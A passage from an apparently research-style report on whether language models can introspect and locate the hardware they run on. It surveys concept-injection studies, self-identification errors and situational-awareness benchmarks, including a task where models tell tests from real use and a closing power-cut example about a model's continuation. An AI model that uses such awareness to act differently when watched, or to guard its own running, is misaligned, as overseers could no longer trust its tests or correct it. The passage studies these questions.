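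Part of each layer of a language model multiplies the layer's input by a large table of weights, W. Bozoukov and colleagues left W as it was and added a second table, αBA, where B is a single column of numbers, A is a single row, and α sets the size of the change. This is called a rank-1 adapter. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while A and B together contain only 2,000. They changed one layer in this way and compared the result with larger adapters in every layer. They also tried adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the output of a layer. The percentages are the shares of responses that they classified as self-aware:

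| Habit | Rank-1 adapter in one layer | Larger adapters in all layers | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 82% | 87% |
| Word game ("ring") | 66% | 72% | 66% |
| Word game ("spring") | 56% | 68% | 61% |

A very small change is enough, which makes the models' self-knowledge look less impressive, because a vector that pushes a model toward risk could affect everything it writes. The model would choose the risky lottery, and it would also answer "risk" when asked whether it preferred risk or safety. Its description would be accurate because the same vector caused the behavior, and the model would not have needed to examine that behavior.

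The vectors for different habits also have little in common. The similarity between those for risky choices and insecure code ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When Bozoukov and colleagues used one habit's vector with questions about the other, only 10% to 22% of responses counted as self-aware. This is some evidence against a general faculty of self-knowledge that serves both habits.

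In either case, the models' behavioral self-models became more accurate, but the models showed no sign of knowing that someone had altered one of their layers. In one question, the model was even told that it had been fine-tuned, and was asked only which way its choices now leaned.

### Noticing a disturbance

A model can describe its own construction accurately without examining it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because of its training (a transformer is the usual design for such models). It would presumably give the same description if its design were different. For a self-report to count as introspection, Lindsey therefore requires that it change when the state it describes changes, and that this influence run inside the network. This excludes conclusions a model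 draws from reading its own earlier output.

Lindsey also requires that the model recognize the state before reporting it. Suppose we ask a model what it is thinking about while we stimulate the part of its network that promotes the word "love". It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because the stimulation pushes it to. Asking whether it notices any *unexpected* thought is a better test, since the stimulation doesn't directly promote the word "yes". Lindsey regards a "yes" as indirect evidence that the model recognized the state.

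As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations of Claude models just before they answered "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and used the difference as a vector for the concept of bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to the activations at one layer while it answered.

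Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it wrote the word. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. But Lindsey emphasizes that the ability is highly unreliable. When the prompt didn't explain the set-up and only asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognized the concept.

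In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the conversation as though Claude had written it. In one example, Opus 4.1 called the word "bread" an accident when asked about it. But when the researchers also added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations from before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intentional. Hardened AIXI similarly compares what it would have chosen with what its body did. But it recalculates its choice, whereas Claude relies on stored traces of its earlier processing, which a researcher can fake.

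*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects an injection. A very large number of features (patterns of activity that respond to something identifiable) in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in different directions. Together they suppress a much smaller group of later features, called gates, which normally push the model toward answering "no". When the researchers reset the gates to their usual activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This suggests that the model answers "yes" largely because its default "no" has been suppressed.

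Text prediction alone doesn't seem to produce the ability to detect injections. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and about as often in trials with one. In OLMo, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, detection first became reliable after the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Training also limits the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

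### Whether the model knows what it has noticed

An injection is a harmless, artificial kind of damage to the computation. A model that detects one has at least a signal that something is wrong. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that this signal carries little or no information about what caused it.

Researchers injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of the injections, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If a model could partly read the concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be near misses, such as "sea" for "oceans".

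The correct guesses may not require introspection, because the injected vector itself makes the model more likely to write the word. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection at the end of the question. Qwen still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the response, while correct ones appeared about 43 words in when the injection was at layer 35.

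In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a model can have some information about which concept was injected into it. They injected concepts into a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters, only during an earlier part of the conversation. By default the model detected 0.3% of injections. After it read a document arguing that introspection is possible for AI, it detected 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. Its guesses among nine concepts then contained 1.05 bits of information about the right one, about a third of the log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, needed to identify it.

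Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection could have left traces that still make the word more likely, even if the model doesn't recognize them as coming from an injection. It seems fairly well established that detection and identification are different processes, since Macar and colleagues also found that they rely on largely separate parts of the network. It is still unclear whether detection itself conveys any content.

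In another control, which matters more for self-location, Lederman and Mahowald asked the models whether a researcher had injected a thought into a *different* model. At many layers, an injection made Qwen say yes about the other model about as often as about itself. Even at a layer where it reported its own injections more often, it sometimes claimed to feel that it had hands (29% of coherent trials at one setting), or agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16.3%). It said yes to the real question more often than to these at that layer, so some detection remains after the correction. Lindsey's unrelated yes-or-no questions would not have revealed this bias, because it appears mainly when the question resembles the original one. At the layers where Qwen says yes about any model, its answer is not evidence that it has located the disturbance in itself.

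### Reporting which parts were active

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report states that, unlike injected thoughts, occur in normal operation. Proprioception is the sense by which people know the position of their limbs. Reports about limb position are easy to check, unlike reports about feelings.

Many language models have layers that contain smaller networks called experts. A router picks a few experts to process each word or piece of a word. Geiping asked the models questions such as which expert had ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". In one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each layer has 256 experts, so a blind guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Other questions concerned which words the model had considered most likely to come next, or what it would have predicted if it had stopped at an earlier layer.

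A model could often answer correctly by memorizing that "cat" usually goes to expert 40. To discourage this, Geiping kept a running table of the most common answers and gave less weight to examples that the table could predict. Training also changes the routing, so answers collected in advance would have gone out of date. Geiping therefore took the correct answer from the same run of the network that the model was learning from.

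The models learned to report routing, likely next words and predictions at earlier layers, though with varying accuracy. They never learned to report the leading expert's share of the routing weight. When the routing changed during training, their reports mostly followed the current routing, so the models had not just learned facts about an older version of themselves. They also did better than chance when Geiping forced the router to choose differently, except when the replacement was a completely random expert.

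This comes closer to substrate knowledge than anything in the earlier experiments, because the experts are components of the running program, though they are not chips. Suppose an operator puts experts 1 to 128 on one chip and experts 129 to 256 on another. A model that could report that expert 40 processed the word "cat" would need only the operator's list of which experts are on which chip to work out which chip had processed the word. But its activations need not contain that list, and the operator could swap the two chips without changing any of the model's answers.

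### Explaining a computation

Knowing which parts of a network were active is different from knowing what they did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared the two as Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, added 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with a more interpretable version and traced which features influenced the answer.

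The model computed the sum along two paths at once. One path estimated the answer as near 92. The other used something like a memorized table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced the answer in the conversation where they asked for this explanation, and found the same features as before.

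The researchers explain the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds by noting that it learned the two skills differently. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while training shaped its method for adding without anyone describing that method. The model's explanation, like its description of itself as "a transformer-based language model", comes from text about the subject and not from inspection, but in this case the text is wrong about the model.

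This is only one example. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the replacement network reproduces the original imperfectly. But one clear case is enough to show that a model can perform a computation correctly without being able to describe it.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to teach models to give better explanations. In one task, a model completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers then replace some of the activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes and to what. A model being trained as an explainer has to predict the result. In a second task, it has to predict how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint.

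Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was better at predicting these effects on itself than Llama 3.1 8B was at predicting them. The scores are percentages of fully correct predictions about Qwen3-8B:

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

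The first task tests a small part of what this report calls dependence. If x includes the activations, the explainer has to predict how the output changes when someone changes x, which it couldn't learn by simulating itself in its current state. Models can evidently put little of this knowledge into words at first, but they can learn some of it from examples.

"Itself" is a loose description, though. Training changes the explainer, so Li and colleagues had it explain a frozen copy of the original model. For replaced activations, they also included the new activations in the explainer's input, so it didn't have to find them in its own processing.

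In a third task, explainers described which kinds of text activate a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B. That model scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But two closely related models, Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1. Li and colleagues think the score depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to those of the model it explains. If so, the advantage doesn't require the two to be the same model, and a high score can't show that an explainer can distinguish itself from similar models.

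### Changing the machine while the text stays the same

All but one of these experiments use software to change a model's weights, activations or input. To test whether a model can sense anything about its machine, researchers need to keep the text the same and change how the hardware runs it. Geiping did this for routing. Processing several requests together rather than one at a time can change the rounding, and when two experts are almost tied, this can change which one the router selects.

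Geiping selected the cases in which the two ways of running the model led to different choices of expert, and asked a model trained to report its routing which expert had come first. It usually named one of the two candidates, but it was effectively guessing between them. In the earlier notation, x changed while h stayed fixed, and the model's report didn't follow the change. Zhang and colleagues' classifier could identify hardware from similar rounding differences, but the trained model apparently couldn't use whatever trace such differences left. A larger model, or one trained specifically for these cases, might do better.

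None of the other designs distinguishes one running process from another. Binder's test would give the same score to two processes running the same weights at sites A and B, whether or not either knew that the other existed. Testing whether a process can locate itself more precisely would need a question whose answer differs between the two, such as whether the process is about to stop.

Researchers have studied damage even less. In the concept-injection experiments, the prompt usually tells the model that a researcher may be interfering with its network, so the model doesn't have to work out what could disturb it. A more demanding test would introduce a real fault, such as memory errors or a chip that rounds incorrectly, without telling the model, and check whether its reports changed. This would test only whether the model notices damage that has already happened. To know its vulnerability,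 the model would also have to predict which events cause such faults. It might be able to predict the effect of every possible change to its activations and still not know that a failed cooling pump can cause one.

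## Knowing about a machine without knowing that it is one's own

The philosopher John Perry once noticed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor and followed it, pushing his cart, to find the shopper who was making the mess. The torn bag was in his own cart. He knew someone was spilling sugar and where that person had been, but he kept spilling it until he realized he was that person.

Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, point out that a better description of the culprit wouldn't have helped Perry. If he had learned that the only bearded philosopher in the market was spilling sugar, he might just have looked harder for a bearded philosopher. He would have checked his own cart only if he also believed that he was the only bearded philosopher there. Getting from "the F is spilling sugar" to "I am spilling sugar" always takes a further belief, "I am F". Similarly, the assistant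 at sites A and B could know every chip at site A by serial number and still not know that some of them are producing its replies.

A machine can use the word "I" without knowing that it refers to itself. Anderson and Perlis imagine a robot called JP-B4 that leaks oil. Its program contains the rule that leaking robots need repair, and a routine that finds the robot with a given name, grabs it and tows it to the shop. If the belief "I am leaking oil" enters its memory, it looks for a robot named "I" and reports that it can't find one. But if the routine has an exception for the name "JP-B4" that makes the robot drive to the shop itself, the belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil" is enough to get it repaired. In their view, a symbol stands for oneself because of its connection to one's own actions. By this standard, a language model that writes "I run in a data center" has a belief about itself only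 if that belief also affects what it expects or does.

### A supercomputer in Mexico

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagined a predictor in the shopper's position. It runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and learns from data about the world, including news stories about an AI project on that supercomputer. It may learn a lot about the project, but it never concludes that the project is itself, because nothing in its world model represents "me". It could even read its own source code and treat the code like any other program.

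Byrnes proposed deliberately building a "self-unaware" system, meaning one whose world model gives no special status to the system, its parts or its effects. Users would ask it for predictions, such as the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. A simple routine would search the world model for this scenario and write it to disk, and the system wouldn't know that it had produced any output. Byrnes hoped that the system would never try to manipulate its users, since it wouldn't know that its answers could affect anything.

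If the cure worked, newspapers would report on the oracle, and the oracle would learn about itself from those reports. Asked next about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that scientists in Mexico would get the answer from their oracle, and it would then have to guess what that oracle would say. The guess would be imperfect because the system can't fully simulate itself, and nothing would require it to match the system's actual output. Byrnes suggested avoiding the problem by asking for a cure found by people without access to any AI oracle.

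This predictor could have three of the four parts of substrate knowledge about the machine in Mexico. It could know what chips the machine contains, that the oracle's answers depend on them, and that a power cut would stop those answers. It would lack only self-location. Hardened AIXI, by contrast, can find the machine that carries out its choices but can't believe that the machine makes them.

### Whether a predictor would stay unaware

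Byrnes first argued that any deterministic computation without further inputs is self-unaware, because it gives the same answer regardless of where it runs. He withdrew this argument after Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can also be a deterministic program. Byrnes counts such agents as self-aware because they represent their own actions. The argument still supports the earlier point about sites A and B, that identical behavior can't reveal which machine a program is running on, but only if the software is well behaved. Byrnes mentions that physical facts about the machine could leak into the world model through race conditions, which are bugs where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

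His second correction concerned Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses. Byrnes had claimed that a computer running it on all the data on the internet would never arrive at a world model containing the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction". But the computer selects a predictive program, and that program might have a model of itself even if the procedure that selected it has none. Byrnes concluded that the answer was "not so obvious". The same distinction applies to neural networks, where the training procedure is a short piece of code with no beliefs, and any self-model would be in the network it produces.

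Shah mainly objected that nobody knows how to build a capable predictor that stays self-unaware. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a search for good predictors may well find one that knows this. He expected this knowledge in two of Byrnes's three examples, a future descendant of GPT-2 and an algorithm modeled on the human neocortex. He set aside the third, Solomonoff induction, because, like AIXI, it can't contain an exact model of itself. Shah agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safer, and doubted only that we could tell in advance whether a system would be one.

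Byrnes answered that to learn how its decisions affect the world, a system must represent its own internal events, such as "I wrote 0 into register X", and observe their consequences. One commenter suggested removing the consequences from the data, but doubted that this would work. The commenter had worked for a company that removed personal details from its advertising data and later found that it could still narrow each record down to three people on average. Byrnes preferred to keep the system from representing its internal events, by designing the software so that information about the computation never enters the world model.

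This design might prevent direct reports about registers, but not inference. The news from Mexico describes a system that has read the whole internet and has no sense of self, and a good reasoner could notice that the description fits whatever is doing the reasoning. Byrnes's proposal requires that the system have no representation of "whatever is doing the reasoning". Shah seems right that we have no method for ensuring this in a system that learns its own representations.

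Byrnes expects self-knowledge to grow quickly once it exists. He thinks a learner that finds deep, general patterns and knows that it exists will notice that its own thoughts and actions resemble those of others. He compares this to discovering gravity by noticing that planets behave like apples. He concludes that the learner would come to understand its inner workings, and that the only way to prevent this would be to keep it from being self-aware.

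A system could plausibly learn general facts about its hardware by analogy. If it knows how computers work and that it is a computer program, it can infer that it has memory and needs power. But the inference can be wrong if the analogy is poor. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition by analogy with how people add, and was wrong about its own method. A system also couldn't learn which computer it is on from an analogy with other programs.

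### Linking experience to hardware

To locate itself more precisely, a reasoner has to connect what it observes to something in its model of the physical world. Bensinger's essay *Building Phenomenological Bridges* explains bridge hypotheses with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai sees a sequence of cyan, yellow and magenta. It believes that the world is a grid of nine tiles, each black, white or gray, and that it is the black tile in the middle. Its four neighbors produce the colors it sees, in the order south, west, north, east.

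Cai could explain the sequence in two ways. In hypothesis A, black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta, but the laws by which tiles change have several exceptions. In hypothesis B, the only law is that adjacent gray and white tiles swap, but a gray tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta. Hypothesis A has a simpler bridge than hypothesis B but more complex physics. Both fit everything Cai has seen, but they differ on what the world contains and what Cai will see next.

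If an agent doesn't penalize complicated bridges, it could believe almost anything. Bensinger's example is a universe consisting of a single apricot, where a separate rule links each atom to some complex experience. If the agent requires bridges to be too simple, it will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped like its own experiences. It therefore has to weigh the complexity of the bridge and the physics together.

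Cai's picture of itself is inadequate because a single tile can't do Cai's reasoning. The computation must happen somewhere, so Cai also needs hypotheses that link its experiences to its own hardware. An AI with a microscope might see that its transistors have two voltages, and would then only have to find out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its memory. People took much longer to link their experiences to their brains. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and we learned otherwise by opening the heads of people who looked like us and inferring that our own heads contain the same organ.

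Engineers could program the correct link into the AI. Bensinger objects that the engineers aren't certain what the correct link is, and that it may stop being correct if the hardware changes. In the example of sites A and B, a fixed belief "I run at site A" would become false when the load balancer sent a message to B.

### Searching the world for one's own program

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism to do without separate bridge rules. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview on an AI research podcast, Kosoy describes an agent that starts from its own source code and has hypotheses that describe the universe from a bird's-eye view. For each hypothesis, the agent looks for where its program is running in that universe and what inputs the program receives there. It should expect to observe those inputs if the hypothesis is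 true.

The difficult part is saying what it means for a universe to run a program. Kosoy's answer uses the fact that an agent can be uncertain about the output of a computation. Suppose the agent's program P takes a camera image and decides which arm to raise, and a hypothesis H describes a world with two robots, each in a red room. The agent works out what H implies if P outputs "left" when given a red room, and then what H implies if P outputs "right". If robot 1 raises its left arm in the first case and its right arm in the second, while robot 2 does the same thing in both, then robot 1 is running P and robot 2 isn't. So H predicts that the agent will see a red room. If nothing in the world of H depended on this output of P, H would not predict a red room, and an agent that saw one would have evidence against H.

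If robot 1's arm jams 20% of the time whatever P outputs, the two cases look the same in that 20%, and the agent treats H as running P in the red room with a probability of about 80%.

(The "infra" part of the name refers to a way of handling uncertainty. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the action whose worst expected result within the set is best. This lets it learn about some parts of the world even if none of its hypotheses is right about the others.)

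When an agent of this kind identifies which machine it runs on, it also recognizes that it depends on that machine. If H implies that a fire will destroy robot 1 tonight, then nothing in tomorrow's world depends on P's output, so the agent expects no more observations under H. AIXI would still plan for the time after the fire.

However, the agent needs to know its own source code. Kosoy considers this easy for a program, since standard tricks let a program obtain its own text. It is much harder for a language model, whose program consists mostly of billions of weights. As Maxwell argued, the model can use these weights without being able to describe them.

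If sites A and B both run P on the same input, the agent can conclude that the universe runs P on that input, but the question of whether there are one or two copies of the agent has no meaning for it. Kosoy defends this by arguing that copies are hard to count. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, and perhaps two servers side by side do too. But a single computer may calculate every byte twice to catch errors caused by cosmic rays, and it is unclear whether that makes one copy or two. The agent can still distinguish between copies with different inputs. If only site A received a certain user's message, then under a complete enough hypothesis, P would be running on that message at site A and nowhere else.

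### Two steps for a language model

A language model can reach a rough version of this conclusion from text. During training, it reads documents that say that model X runs on certain chips. In use, a cue such as "you are X" tells it which of the models in those documents it is. Together, the two imply that it runs on those chips. If the model isn't sure about either step, the probability that it runs on chips of type c is

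$$P(\text{I run on }c)=\sum_m P(\text{I am }m)\;P(m\text{ runs on }c)$$

where m ranges over the models it might be. Suppose the cue makes it 90% sure that it is X, X handles 40% of its requests on Google's TPUs, and none of the other candidates uses TPUs. It should then give a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to running on a TPU. Even complete confidence in the cue would raise this only to 0.4, because the cue identifies a product and not a machine.

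Berglund and colleagues tested whether models can act on facts from training documents. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", and on statements such as "Latent AI makes Pangolin". They then asked, without mentioning Pangolin or German, how Latent AI's assistant would answer "What's the weather like today?" To pass, a model had to recall that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, and then reply in German.

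The models failed when the training data contained only one version of each description. When Berglund and colleagues paraphrased each description in 300 ways, models succeeded if the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded if it named only the company. Larger models did better. These were versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. The successes matter more here, because the models acted on a description without having seen any examples of the behavior. As with the robot JP-B4, the fact had become connected to what they did. But a model can pass by playing the part of Latent AI's assistant without believing that it is that assistant.

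### Believing the cue

Models can accept an identity from a single line of text. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two model names after each. On the public website, GPT-4o favored GPT over Gemini in 98% of its choices. Through OpenAI's developer interface, the figure was 53%, close to chance. The likely reason is that the website gave the model instructions identifying it as ChatGPT and the developer interface didn't.

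When Lehr and colleagues then told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it favored GPT 94% of the time. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favored GPT only 0.2% of the time and associated words like "I" and "mine" with Gemini instead of GPT. Mentioning a name didn't explain the effect, since "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce the same preference for GPT. GPT-4o even favored Kingo, a language model the researchers had made up, when they told it that it was Kingo.

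True and false cues therefore had much the same effect, which suggests that GPT-4o had little other information about which model it was. A model in this position can't correct a false premise, and anything it infers from that premise about its maker or chips will also be wrong.

Chat models also get a cue from the chat template, a layout whose special markers show whether each message came from the system, the user or the assistant. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) asked eight small open models about themselves with and without this template. With it, 53% of answers contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and 1% claimed experiences such as feelings. Without it, 36% contained a disclaimer and 15% claimed experiences. The weights were the same, so a model's description of itself depends partly on the layout of the text. This result adds to the doubts raised by the introspection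 experiments, and so does the finding in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) that what models say about themselves is mostly generic.

The template also marks which earlier messages are the model's own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, compared the activations of 25 open models when the same text appeared in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 of them, the activations for the assistant message were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of these 13 models could also identify which messages were theirs. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. None of the models without this difference in activations could do this.

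The researchers also removed the mark in six models by replacing a few components of the activations for an assistant message with those for the same text in a user message. The models then almost never said they had written the message. Li, Li and colleagues also had models play a guessing game in which a message announced that its writer had picked the secret number. A model should wait for a guess if the message is its own and guess if it is the user's. In the models that could play the game, editing the mark changed which role they took, although nobody had asked them who wrote the message.

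This is self-location in a useful sense, since the model picks out one participant in the transcript as itself and acts accordingly. But anyone who can edit the transcript can add text the model didn't write to the assistant's messages, and the model will treat it as its own. The test also can't distinguish site A from site B, because both receive the same markers.

### Models that mistake themselves for others

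Without a clear cue, a model has to infer its identity from its training, and much of the internet text about AI assistants describes other models. *Some models don't identify with their official name* (2026) reports a survey in which 36 of 102 models named a different model as themselves on at least one prompt. DeepSeek V3 reasoned that it should respond "As ChatGPT". Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another.

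Some of these mistakes are stable. According to *Who do LLMs self identify as* (2026), when Kimi K2 and two related models misidentified themselves, they named a version of Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Another model, Perceptron Mk1, gave a wrong name in 88% of cases, but its answers included more than a dozen identities. Kimi seems to have a definite but false belief about which model it is, while Perceptron Mk1 seems to have no settled belief.

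In the survey, some models that misidentified themselves were also asked how they knew who they were. One version of Kimi replied that its identity was a property of its weights, training data and architecture. This is a reasonable account of what determines a model's identity, but the model had no access to those facts. Another version admitted that it couldn't inspect its own weights.

Developers can apparently reduce such errors. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, hid questions about identity inside stories, puzzles and pictures, and counted how often 16 models directly claimed to be something else. The rates ranged from 0% to 82%. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between two successive versions of Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain suspect that developers trained the newer versions more thoroughly on their identity, but haven't confirmed this. If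 they are right, the newer versions improved because they learned a cue better, which a model could do without any better access to its own weights or chips.

A model that is mistaken about its identity can also hold false beliefs about its hardware. A self-published report by DeepSim describes a model labeled ornith-1.5:35b that insisted it was Claude and gave a coherent but false account of running on Anthropic's infrastructure. This is a single anecdote from a weak source, but we would expect it if the model followed the two steps correctly from a false premise. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists related errors, such as claiming another model's abilities or linking to another company's documentation.

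Even the operator's label may be wrong. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from their one-word answers, found a service that sold access to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but was apparently running Google's Gemma 4. Token counts supported this conclusion. Tokens are the pieces into which models divide text, and services charge by the token. For three test messages, the service's counts matched Gemma's 20, 43 and 24, not Llama's 15, 40 and 21. A system prompt based on the label would have identified the model as Llama. An outsider could have checked this using the token counts on the bill, but the model couldn't easily have checked it.

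### Scores on situational awareness

Laine and colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to measure such abilities. It contains more than 12,000 questions in seven categories. The questions test, among other things, whether a model can recognize its own text, predict its own behavior and follow instructions that require it to know what it is.

Even base models, trained only to predict text, scored above chance on questions about their own situation, and models further trained as assistants did better. This is some evidence against Byrnes's hope that a descendant of GPT-2 would stay unaware of itself. However, the wording of the questions may hint at the answers. "Are you a language model?" is probably addressed to a language model, so a good text predictor could answer correctly without having already concluded anything about itself.

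In one task, a model must tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from a real user, which is self-location in time rather than space. *Revising Stages-Oversight* notes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better on it than the 50% expected from guessing. Scores on the dataset have risen since. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* page, which tracks newer models on a smaller version of the dataset, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 85%.

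*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined how well such studies measure what they are meant to. It recommends caution about the dataset on every criterion, including whether the questions capture situational awareness and whether the results carry over to other settings. It concludes that the 2024 results are weak evidence that the models lacked situational awareness. Those results come from older models, but the concern about the questions also applies to the newer scores.

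The total score is hard to interpret as a measure of substrate knowledge. TakeOverBench's definition of situational awareness includes knowing about server locations, but a model can recognize its own text and predict its own answers without knowing anything about servers. A score of 85% is good evidence that a model knows what kind of thing it is, but not that it knows where it is running.

### What "I" refers to

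Whether a fire at site A stops the assistant depends on what "the assistant" means, and the question "Where am I running?" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that site A is writing the current reply and that the service sends the whole transcript along with each new message. The answer then depends on what the model means by "I":

| "I" refers to | Where it is | What a fire at site A does |
|---|---|---|
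| The process writing this reply | Site A | Ends it |
| The conversation | Wherever the next message goes | Interrupts it, and site B can continue |
| The weights | Both sites | Destroys one copy |
| The character that the model plays | Wherever any model plays it | Very little |

The character doesn't need the same weights, since a new version of the model, or another company's model with suitable instructions, could continue it. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, "I" is a program together with the history it has received. This definition comes closest to the conversation in the table, but it excludes a continuation by different weights, which would be a different program.

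Models don't seem to have a settled view of what "I" refers to. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* (2026) extends an experiment from *The Artificial Self* (2026). The experiment gives a model an identity in its system prompt and offers it the chance to switch to others. Models sometimes preferred keeping a self-contradictory identity to switching to a coherent one. This effect was weaker but still present in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A model's preference for one meaning of "I" is therefore poor evidence that this meaning fits how the model runs.

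The meaning of "I" also determines which facts the model needs. If "I" means the weights or the character, the model could in principle learn most of what there is to know about its location from documents written before the conversation. If "I" means the process writing this reply, it can't, because the load balancer assigns the site only when the message arrives.

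## When prediction or action requires facts about the hardware

Suppose someone tells the assistant, in its instructions, which site is handling the current message and whether the chips there are working properly. This information usually helps the assistant very little in predicting its own replies, but it can be almost arbitrarily valuable when the assistant has to make a decision.

### The most that prediction can gain

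Let X be the state of the hardware and Y the assistant's next reply. A predictor that doesn't know X can at best use the average policy $\bar\pi(y|h)$, which weights each $\pi_x$ by the probability of x. A predictor that knows X = x can use $\pi_x(y|h)$ itself. If the reply is y, the second predictor's penalty is lower by the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. The average saving over all states and replies is a quantity called the mutual information:

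$$I(Y;X|h)=\sum_x p(x|h)\sum_y \pi_x(y|h)\,\log_2\frac{\pi_x(y|h)}{\bar\pi(y|h)}$$

Since $\bar\pi(y|h)$ includes $\pi_x(y|h)$ with weight p(x|h), the fraction can't be larger than 1/p(x|h). The average saving therefore can't exceed

$$H(X|h)=\sum_x p(x|h)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(x|h)}$$

which is the entropy of X given the history. On average over histories, this is at most the entropy of X.

If sites A and B are equally likely, knowing the site reduces a predictor's penalty by at most 1 bit. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, knowing whether a fault is present reduces the penalty by at most about 0.0015 bits per request on average, because the reduction could be 13 bits on the faulty request but is almost nothing on the other 9,999. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests for forged prescriptions, a predictor that knew the assistant's refusal rate still had a penalty of 141 bits. Knowing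 about faults this rare could reduce that penalty by at most 1.5 bits.

The predictor gains nothing unless it has information about the current state. With an exact model of how a fault corrupts replies but no evidence of whether one is happening, it can do no better than the average policy. If the state stays the same throughout a conversation, the bound applies to the whole conversation. Knowing the site then saves at most 1 bit in total, however many replies there are, because a predictor that starts without this information can infer what it can about the site from earlier replies.

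A small saving per request can still add up if the machine is in a fresh state for each one. Suppose that describing the machine and its faults takes 20 more bits than describing only the assistant's behavior. If the longer hypothesis saves 0.0015 bits per request, it makes up the difference after about 14,000 requests. A developer has far more transcripts than that, but the transcripts would have to include some sign of the fault, such as a server log entry.

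### A power cut at site A

Suppose the assistant is doing a job worth 100 points and is equally likely to be running at A or B. A technician asks it to approve a power cut at A. It can approve the cut now, which destroys the job if the assistant is at A, or postpone the cut until the job is finished, which loses 1 point.

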